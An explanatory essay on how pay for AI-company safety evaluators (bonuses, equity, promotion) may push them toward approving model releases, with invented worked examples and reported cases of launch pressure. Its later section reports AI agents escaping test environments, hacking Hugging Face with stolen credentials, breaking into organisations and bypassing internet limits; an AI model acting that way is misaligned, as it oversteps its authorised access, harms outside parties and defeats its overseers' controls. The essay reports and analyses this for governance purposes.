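# Bonuses, promotion and launch pressure: how safety staff at AI companies are paid, and how their pay could be separated from product releases

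## Who judges the safety of a release, and how those people are paid

Before customers can use a large AI model, safety staff at the company that developed it look for dangers in it. Safety staff are employees whose job includes testing a model for dangerous behaviour, judging its risks, or advising on its release. They try to find out, for instance, whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into computer networks by itself. Risk evaluators are the safety staff whose findings feed directly into the release decision, which is the choice to deploy a model, delay it, restrict it or withhold it. The company that hopes to profit from the release also pays the evaluators, often partly in its own shares, so they have a financial stake in the model they are supposed to judge honestly.

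In a hypothetical case, a risk evaluator is running the last biology tests on a model seven days before its launch. An earlier version refused nearly every dangerous request. After a late round of training to make it more helpful, the final version answers a few of those requests when she splits them into harmless-looking pieces. She thinks a fix and a retest would take three weeks. She could be wrong, since her sample is small and a specialist would have to judge whether the answers would help anybody. Her manager has promised the launch date to the product team, her performance review is next month, and some of her shares vest next quarter. These pressures may not affect her judgment at all, but she could defensibly write either "needs further testing" or "should not ship" in her report.

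### From test result to release decision

Where her report goes depends on the company's safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

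Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Version 2, April 2025), staff test whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, be used for cyberattacks or improve AI systems, then write up the results. A model counts as "High" in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model counts as "Critical" if it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends a course of action. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

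Much depends on how people interpret the word "sufficiently". No test score determines whether that standard has been met, so people senior to the evaluator rely on how she describes her result and how worried she sounds.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR compared, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model had crossed a threshold, a second report on the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision, and the company informed its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, so these steps may have changed.

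The power to overrule Anthropic's management is divided. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the share prospectus, adds that employees have a special class of share with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. It concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, staff who own shares have a small part in the last line of control as well as in the first.

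Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find that argument adequate before the model's general release.

The evaluator does not make the final decision at any of these companies. Her finding passes through a manager and a committee, and at OpenAI (and at Anthropic under version 2.2) it ends with a chief executive who is also responsible for revenue. The pay of at least two groups therefore matters: the people who write the finding and the people who act on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario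 Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not bend to business or political pressure. His promise does not address the incentives of the people who write the findings. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, though thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that it will not slow down unless its competitors do too.

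### The parts of pay

Salary is the simplest part of pay. Employees receive it every month whatever happens to a launch, and it changes mainly with their level, meaning their rank within the company.

An annual bonus is cash on top of salary. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying the employee's salary by a target percentage for their level, a factor for their manager's rating of their performance, and a factor for the company's results. With a salary of $300,000, a target of 20% and both factors at 1, the bonus is $60,000. An individual factor of 0.85 lowers it to $51,000, and one of 1.25 raises it to $75,000. Some companies add a factor for the team's goals. If those goals include a launch date, then even if nobody mentions the date to a safety evaluator on the team, her bonus depends partly on whether the team meets it.

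Equity is pay in company shares or rights to shares, so it is worth more when the company is worth more. Its two main forms are stock options and restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the award, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, the option has an intrinsic value of $80. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, free of charge, once certain conditions are met. An option can end up worthless if the share price falls below the exercise price, while a stock unit keeps some value as long as the share does.

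Vesting is the schedule or condition by which promised equity becomes the employee's own. Most equity vests in monthly or quarterly portions over several years, and an employee who resigns or loses the job forfeits whatever has not vested. Vesting can also depend on an event, such as a stock market listing. Usually, the size of an equity award depends on the employee's level and performance rating, and its eventual value depends on the value of the whole company.

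Promotion raises an employee's pay in every later year, because a higher level brings a higher salary, a higher bonus target and larger equity awards. It depends on the manager's support and often on a panel of senior colleagues who want evidence of impact. A shipped product is easier to present as evidence than a release that somebody prevented.

Deferral means paying part of an award years later, so that the results of a decision can show first. Malus cancels an award that the company has not yet paid, and clawback recovers one that it has. All three depend on timing and on somebody's judgement of what went wrong, and the written conditions for using them matter a great deal. Anthropic has a clawback policy for its executives, and Financial Express (2026) describes the trigger as a restatement of the company's accounts. Under that trigger, a release that turned out to be dangerous would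 not by itself lead to a clawback.

### Mostly shares, or shares and a rated bonus

Google, Meta and Microsoft pay employees a salary, stock units in a listed company and an annual cash bonus that depends partly on the individual's performance review. Meta's yearly statements to shareholders have described its executives' bonuses as the product of eligible salary, bonus target, individual performance and company performance. A manager's opinion therefore affects an employee's cash pay every year. A three-week delay to one model, however, would probably be hard to detect in the share price, which also reflects businesses such as advertising, office software or cloud services.

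Models are nearly the whole business at Anthropic and OpenAI, and equity is the part of pay that can make an employee rich. For years OpenAI gave staff units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and it later moved to ordinary shares. It is not yet publicly listed, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) says it may explore a listing as early as 2027. Until it lists, its employees can turn equity into cash mainly when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's staff were in the same position until November 2026. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in one 2025 buyback, people with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each.

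Even where a company pays a rated bonus, an employee's shares can be worth more than the bonus. Microsoft has reportedly offered top AI engineers salaries above $400,000 and joining awards of nearly $2 million in shares (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). If such an award vests over four years, it is worth about $500,000 a year, several times a 20% bonus on that salary. These offers were for sought-after engineers in a bidding contest, and safety staff may get much less.

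It is harder to tell how much a manager's opinion affects pay at Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to individual researchers, and TechRepublic quotes him as saying that doing so would compromise the company's "compensation principles, our principles of fairness". He did not think one person should earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. If Anthropic holds to this, managers would have less room to reward or punish anyone through pay within a level, and promotion between levels would matter more.

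### What Anthropic disclosed before its listing

Anthropic's prospectus for selling its shares to the public, filed on 26 October 2026, disclosed the pay of three executives. The figures below are for 2025 and come from Financial Express. Those in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026) match.

| 2025 pay | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Daniela Amodei, president | Krishna Rao, chief financial officer |
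|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | none |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | none |
| Other (security, share buyback, pension) | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

The components add up to the totals, so these three executives received no cash bonus in 2025, whether for meeting a yearly revenue target or a safety one. Many companies that go public do report cash bonuses. The sample wording on the law firm Cooley's *executive compensation* page describes them as being for "achievement of corporate performance goals as determined by our compensation committee", the group of directors that sets or approves senior pay. The three executives did receive equity, and NDTV Profit reports that the company's reason was to keep its leaders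 and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

One year's total is a poor guide to what an executive stands to gain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026) puts Amodei above the heads of Alphabet and Amazon on this measure. Yet Alphabet's Sundar Pichai, at $10.9 million, received $213.9 million on a different measure that counts changes in the value of his unvested shares. Rao's $720,250 misleads in the same way, because he received 14 million options on joining in 2024, at an exercise price of $1.30. (The Straits Times has 1.4 million, but the options he had exercised and those he still held at the end of 2025 add up to 14 million.)

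The table also shows the stock units at their value on the day of the award. Each of the Amodeis received 1,717,000 units in June 2025. At the $83 a share that investors paid in the November offering, each award comes to about $142 million, roughly fifteen times the figure in the table. The board made further awards in 2026. The Amodeis' salaries also nearly doubled, from $700,000 at the end of 2025 to $1.38 million from 1 July 2026, which is about 1% of that $142 million.

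The co-founders hold even more. Financial Express reported that Forbes estimated Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion at the offer price, and that of his co-founder Jared Kaplan at $19.9 billion. Anthropic named Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, so under version 2.2 of its policy the two people with the final say on a model's safety were both among the company's largest individual shareholders. All seven co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, which reduces what they personally stand to gain. But the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), and a donor can also want a high share price.

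The executives' stock units carried two conditions: the holder had to stay at the company, and the registration of the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, had to take effect. The October filing did not meet the second condition because, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO, Plans Nasdaq Listing* noted, the registration was not yet effective. The second condition was met on 18 November, when the regulator declared the registration effective, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Trading began the next day. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

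Ordinary employees very likely had the same condition. Anthropic stated that if the offering had closed on 30 June, it would have booked $2.9 billion of accumulated expense for stock units, which is far too much to cover only three executives. So until the day of registration, staff with such units could work through their whole vesting schedule and still own none of the shares. Any delay to the listing would have delayed this part of their pay, and a safety problem serious enough to alarm investors might have caused such a delay.

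According to the prospectus, all outstanding options had an intrinsic value of $98.205 billion on 30 June 2026, including $50.077 billion for options that holders could already exercise. The total works out to about $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, but hardly anyone's options are worth close to that average. The total includes executives' options. At the offer price, the 13.9 million options Rao still held at the end of 2025 would show a gain of over $1.1 billion. Former employees may also hold some of the options.

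Newer staff probably have few of these options or none. The options' average exercise price was $2.89, but those the board awarded in February 2026 were priced at $17.66, so most of the outstanding options must be older than that. The number of employees grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so well over half of them had been there for less than a year. A risk evaluator who joined in 2022 may have tens of millions of dollars at stake, while one who joined last summer may have only a stock award that has barely begun to vest. The filing does not show how the equity is spread across the workforce, as IBTimes UK notes.

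Employees cannot sell all their shares at once either. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell a further 35% after the annual results for 2026. Limits on the rest end by 17 May 2027, according to Bercea. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two opportunities, most staff will have to use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day waiting period for many of them. The plans make it harder for a risk evaluator who knows of an unpublished problem to sell before the market hears of it. But she will also know weeks ahead on which day the share price will matter to her. One proposal is to pay risk evaluators in cash, which would remove their exposure to the share price.

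### What is public about the pay of safety staff

Almost all of the detail above concerns three executives, because US securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose individual pay only for their top executives and directors. Anthropic's outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. Everyone else's pay appears only in totals. The press accounts of the prospectus do not break the options down by team, so they don't show what safety staff hold, or whether they hold more or less than the engineers whose models they test.

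Job advertisements reveal a little about how safety staff are paid. California requires employers with 15 or more workers to state a salary range in each advertisement, including those for safety jobs in San Francisco. Employers need not state bonus targets or the size of equity awards, although salary is the part of pay that depends least on a launch.

METR sorts the contents of the safety frameworks under nine headings, from capability thresholds to accountability. Pay is not one of them, so the frameworks are not an obvious place to look for this information either. A developer may have published bonus or promotion criteria for its safety staff elsewhere, such as in a career guide or on a recruitment page, and internal criteria surely exist wherever managers give ratings. To know whether the evaluator in the invented case would lose anything by writing "should not ship", an outsider would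 need those criteria, the size and dates of her equity awards, and the name of the person who signs her review.

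## Working out where pay pushes towards approval

The evaluator in the invented case has two defensible ways of wording her report. To work out what the harsher wording would cost her, she has to look at each part of her pay, not just the total, and ask whether it would shrink, by how much, and what would trigger the cut. Some parts shrink only if her objection succeeds and the launch is delayed. Others can shrink because she objected, even if the company overrules her and launches on time.

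### Five ways an objection can cost money

She loses a bonus tied to a launch date only if the launch slips. If the company overrules her and launches on time, she gets the money like everybody else. A two-day delay can lose her as much as a two-month delay, so the bonus discourages a quick retest just as strongly as a long one. Her teammates would lose their bonuses too, which gives even those with no opinion about the biology a reason to hope she finds nothing.

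Other payments can be mistaken for launch bonuses. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and engineers in several groups, including safety, according to Gülen's *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (2025). About 1,000 people were to receive it in quarterly payments over two years, with top researchers getting several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Altman's stated reason was competition for AI talent, and the timing alone is not evidence that the money depended on the launch. Classifying such a payment requires knowing what staff would have received if the launch had moved by a month.

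A company-wide bonus also shrinks only if the objection succeeds and the delay affects the year's results. In the earlier example of a $60,000 bonus, the evaluator would lose $3,000 if a delay lowered the company factor from 1 to 0.95. With a 30% chance that her objection causes the delay, her expected loss is $900. This is probably the weakest of the five channels.

Equity works the same way on a larger scale. Adam Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) argues that nearly everyone at AI companies whose job is to sound the alarm stands to lose huge sums by doing so, because their shares would probably fall if the company stopped building and releasing models. An objection that fails to stop a launch does not affect the share price unless it leaks, but the employee who raised it could still lose her job and, with it, her unvested equity.

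If the manager who rates her is responsible for the launch date, she can lose money just for speaking up. An individual factor of 0.85 would cut the same bonus by $9,000, and her next equity award may also be smaller. An objection that fails could hurt her rating more than one that succeeds, because she would have held people up and then, in her manager's view, been wrong. A manager who values caution might instead raise her rating for the same report. Whether her rating rises or falls depends on what the manager has promised and to whom.

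Promotion criteria that count shipped work can also penalise her whether or not the launch slips. If it does, she has one fewer release to list in her promotion case. If it doesn't, she has still spent weeks on retests and meetings while a colleague finished something the panel can look up. Even a small drop in her chance of promotion can cost her more than losing a whole bonus.

### The cost of objecting in an invented example

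The cost of objecting is the pay an employee can expect to lose by advising against a release. It is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by how much the objection raises its probability, then adding up the results. The figures in this example are invented.

The evaluator holds $3 million in shares. She thinks an objection has a 30% chance of delaying the launch. A delay would cut the share price by 1%, or $30,000 on her holding, so her expected loss on the shares is $9,000. A delay would also forfeit a launch bonus of $30,000, which adds another $9,000. She is hoping for a promotion worth $400,000 over the coming years, and objecting lowers her chance of getting it from 30% to 20% whether or not the launch moves. That ten-point drop costs her $40,000. In total:

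cost of objecting = 30% × ($30,000 + $30,000) + 10% × $400,000 = $58,000

Salaries for many roles at OpenAI typically start at over $200,000, according to Fortune (2026), so $58,000 would be about three and a half months' pay at that level. That figure leaves out the lower rating and the smaller company-wide bonus described above, which would bring the total to about $68,000. If objecting also carried a 1% risk of dismissal and she had $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss would rise by another $10,000.

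More than two-thirds of the $58,000 comes from the promotion, the one part that doesn't depend on whether she succeeds. Suppose her chance of delaying the launch were only 5%, a sixth of what it was, perhaps because she is junior or the committee has already made up its mind. Her cost would drop by only about a quarter, to $43,000. Penalties for raising a concern therefore most strongly deter people who expect to be overruled.

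### When shares favour caution

The example has so far assumed that launching on time poses no risk to the share price. If it instead has a 2% chance of causing an incident that halves the price, and a delay would remove this risk, then launching on time carries an expected loss of $30,000 for her (2% of half her $3 million). Her objection has a 30% chance of preventing that loss, which is worth $9,000 to her. This exactly cancels the $9,000 she expected to lose on her shares by objecting. The cost of objecting falls to $49,000, all of it from the bonus and the promotion.

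Taken alone, her shares favour a delay whenever the chance of an incident, multiplied by the fall in their value it would cause, exceeds the fall that the delay would cause. Here the break-even chance is 2%, because a 2% chance of a 50% fall is an expected loss of 1%, the same as the loss from a delay. The number of shares does not affect this threshold, so it is the same for a chief executive with a hundred times as many, though he makes the final decision and has far more money at stake. The chance of an incident would have to be about 13% to outweigh her bonus and promotion as well.

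Some research supports the idea that investors have reason to want caution. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study of what three leading AI companies publish and why, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list reputation among the corporate incentives for safety research. They expect a good safety record to attract staff and customers, and safer models to reduce the reputational damage from a large incident. Employees who hold shares have a financial stake in these outcomes.

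But harm to outsiders enters her calculation only as far as it affects the share price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous, or pay less for it, so some carelessness reduces a company's revenue. The victims of an engineered disease may never have been customers, and they have to rely mainly on liability, the company's legal duty to compensate them. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but these points rest on a long economic literature about accidents.

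Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for a single company at about $20 billion and uses that sum to test whether AI companies could pay for a catastrophe. In 2025, with Anthropic valued at about $60 billion, he thought paying that much might bankrupt it unless investors put in more money. Anthropic opened trading in November 2026 at a valuation of around $2 trillion, of which $20 billion is 1%. If the evaluator works at a company of that size, and it pays $20 billion in compensation and its market value falls by the same amount, she loses $30,000 on her holding. If the incident has a 2% chance of happening, the 30% chance of preventing it is worth $180 to her. It would still be worth $180 if the victims had suffered $200 billion of damage and recovered only a tenth. Lost customers and new regulation could cut the share price much further, but she could lose no more than her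 $3 million, even if the incident wiped out the company. The 30% chance of preventing that loss would be worth $18,000 to her, however many people the incident would kill.

Timing further weakens her incentive to be cautious. An incident affects her wealth only if it happens before she sells. If half of the 2% risk falls after that date, the $9,000 becomes $4,500, while the cost of a delay arrives within weeks. Trout quotes a similar point that managers are hard to hold to account for preventing very rare accidents, because they stay in their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. He also cites psychological research in which people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them. An evaluator who rounds 2% down to zero will ignore the $9,000 when deciding.

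Stock options can strengthen the incentive to launch. An option with an exercise price of $75 has an intrinsic value of $8 when the share trades at $83. A 1% fall in the share price removes 83 cents, about a tenth of that value. If the share price halves, the holder loses the full $8 but no more. On intrinsic value alone, the holder would therefore gain from a delay only if the chance of the incident were above about 10%, compared with 2% for shares. Old options with a very low exercise price, like most of those outstanding at Anthropic, behave almost exactly like shares.

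Suppose instead that the evaluator finds the dangerous behaviour across the company's whole line of models, and that acting on this more serious finding would cut the share price by 20%. Her holding would lose $600,000, and a 30% chance of that gives an expected loss of $180,000. If everything else stays the same, the two cases compare as follows.

| Expected cost to the evaluator (invented figures) | Delay cuts the price by 1% | Finding cuts the price by 20% |
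|---|---|---|
| Shares | $9,000 | $180,000 |
| Launch bonus | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Promotion | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of objecting, before counting the incident | $58,000 | $229,000 |
| Value of avoiding the incident | −$9,000 | −$9,000 |
| Cost of objecting | $49,000 | $220,000 |

A finding this serious would presumably mean that the risk of an incident was above 2%. But the risk would have to exceed 40% before objecting was better for the value of her shares, and 50% before it was better for her pay as a whole. Scholl's argument is therefore strongest for findings that would stop a company from releasing models, and much weaker for those that would lead only to a three-week retest. It also depends on the market not finding out about the flaw some other way. If the flaw had an even chance of coming to light after the launch and cutting the price by the same 20%, objecting would cost her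 only $90,000 on her shares instead of $180,000, provided she hadn't sold them first.

### How a rewarded date draws effort away from testing

These sums all assume that the evaluator has already found a problem, but pay can also affect how hard she looks for one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech.

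In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. She keeps adding effort to a task until a little more of it would cost her more, in tiredness or lost time, than it would bring in. The unmeasured task brings in nothing extra, so when the reward for the measured task goes up, she moves effort over to it. If the measurement is accurate, the best reward from the employer's point of view is:

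reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

Each value is what the employer gains from one more hour of that work. The amount displaced is how many hours of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra hour of measured work. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward moves closer to zero, because rewarding the measured work makes her pay depend partly on luck.

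Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour spent getting a model ready for launch is worth $300 to the company, an hour spent searching for unexpected dangers is worth $500, and each additional hour of launch work displaces 0.4 hours of searching. That lost searching is worth $200, so the best reward for launch work is $100 an hour, a third of what the work is worth on its own. If an hour of searching is worth $1,000 instead, the formula gives minus $100. A company is unlikely to fine people for launch work, and if they could avoid the fine by working more slowly, the sensible reward would be zero, even though launch work is valuable and easy to measure.

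Holmstrom and Milgrom asked why home remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and make homeowners miserable. In their model, the builder doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and doesn't care how he divides it between speed and workmanship. On fixed pay, he divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless without good workmanship, the best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

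A launch date resembles the builder's deadline. Everyone can see whether the team met it, but a report of no danger looks much the same whether the search was thorough or hurried. The model predicts that an evaluator whose bonus depends on the date will finish the required tests and skip experiments that nobody asked for. She might report everything she found honestly, but she would have found less and would have no objection to make.

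Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from American fast food. Franchisees at the time paid the parent company at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. Their model attributes this difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant hurts himself, but an employed manager with a strong sales bonus could run it down at the company's expense. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't test it on anything like a safety team.

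How far the prediction applies here depends on several assumptions, including that the tasks compete for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their main version rules out tasks that help each other. When tasks do help each other, rewarding the measured one can improve the other. If the evaluator finds problems by running biology tests, a bonus for completing a set of them might well lead her to find more problems, though a bonus for completing them by Friday is less likely to.

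The extreme result, in which any deadline bonus makes the builder abandon the unmeasured work, assumes that he doesn't care how he divides his time. People usually do care, so a small bonus probably has a small effect. The model also assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, as commission does. Promotions and launch bonuses are all-or-nothing, so they may have little influence for most of the year and a very strong influence in the last week before a deadline.

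Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to give hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and easy-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the second worker. They warn that the two kinds of task cannot always be separated. A company with a dedicated safety team has already separated them to some extent, but a team bonus based in part on the launch date partly undoes that separation.

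The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that the formula measures value to the company. If most of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders who cannot recover their losses, an hour spent preventing it is worth less to the company than to the world. So the company could follow the formula perfectly and still reward launch work too much.

### Where professional motivation weakens the prediction

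Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their job up to a point, so teachers, for example, will teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it. Many safety staff presumably chose their field because they worry about what AI models could do, and a bonus for punctuality won't stop them from looking for dangers.

The model can accommodate this if the evaluator puts a personal value on each hour of searching, high for the first few hours, when she checks the most frightening possibilities, and lower for later ones. She will keep searching until another hour is worth less to her than the reward for launch work. A bigger launch bonus makes her stop sooner, but it doesn't stop her from checking what frightens her most. Her motivation should therefore protect obvious tests and the reporting of alarming results better than follow-up work that probably won't find anything. In the invented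 case, she would almost certainly report that the AI model answers dangerous requests when she splits them up. It is harder to say whether she would have thought of splitting them up with the launch date approaching.

How much the $49,000 matters also depends on her motivation. An objection would cost her that much, and plenty of people would pay it to prevent a disaster they believed was coming. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* thought normal equity pay would be reasonable if every evaluator were an incorruptible altruist, but still preferred cash given the situation at actual AI companies.

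Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the values of employees and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives would suggest. But they left values out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the sums at stake grow. Good motives can also favour approval. An evaluator who believes that her company is more careful than its competitors has an unselfish reason to want it to stay ahead.

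She will also face the choice more than once. A company may release several models a year, and each release brings a new date and possibly a new bonus. Someone who would give up $49,000 once over a result she was sure of may object only in the cases she is surest about. She might not object to the result in the invented case, because the sample is small and no specialist has given an opinion yet.

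## What has been reported about launch pressure on safety staff

The evaluator's calculation assumes that a launch date puts pressure on the people who test a model. Evidence of this pressure comes mainly from OpenAI, where current and former staff have complained about rushing since 2024. Hardly any of their complaints mention bonuses, ratings or promotion.

### Shorter tests, 2024 to early 2026

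OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later The Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that safety staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before the tests began. A member of the testing team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that it had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The leaders' launch date is enough to explain the hurry, whether or not anyone's bonus depended on meeting it.

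Jan Leike, who jointly led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, resigned in the same week as the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike was complaining about priorities and about computing power for his team, which did long-term research rather than pre-launch testing. By late August eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). People leave companies for many reasons, so the number of departures is weaker evidence than Leike's explanation.

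In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had once taken months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests and attributed the change to competition. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

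Some testing can be done faster because a new model often resembles one that the company has already tested, and software can run a known set of questions overnight. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, which the tester said had taken two months to find. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will drop this kind of open-ended search when they are rewarded only for meeting the release date. The Financial Times' explanation doesn't need that model, since testers who have less than a week will skip the search however they are paid.

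The complaints from early 2026 are harder to use as evidence of launch pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he didn't specify why he was leaving, and a complaint this general is hard to check or answer. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. She was worried about how the company's income would affect its promises, rather than how employees' pay affects their findings. OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers.

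### Releases and training runs stopped in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies repeatedly delayed work because of safety problems. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused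 the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A week later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

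OpenAI's decision to abandon its planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to the idea that people paid in shares will always find a way to approve a launch. The company's own tests found a problem, and it dropped the release before the model had hurt anyone outside the company. It did not need a new pay scheme to do this. Presumably the people who ran the tests, and many of those who acted on the results, held OpenAI equity.

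The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed incidents. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it, and by then carrying on as usual would have been commercially risky too. Even GPT-6.1 Astra had a defect that could hurt sales as well as safety, because businesses that let an agent into their systems want it to stay within its instructions. Most customers would never notice the biology result in the invented case. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably also easier to postpone because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier.

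The stops therefore show that companies can act on an alarming, well-supported finding. They are weaker evidence of what happens to a doubtful one, such as a result from a small sample that no specialist has reviewed, where the evaluator has to decide whether to raise it at all.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In his Atlantic essay of 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

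He objects above all to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards as they appear. This practice more or less guarantees occasional failures, and he thinks they are becoming too serious to learn from. One of his examples is the September training run. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model off automatically, as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, and Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy". In passages that thezvi reprinted, he adds that as far as he knows he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

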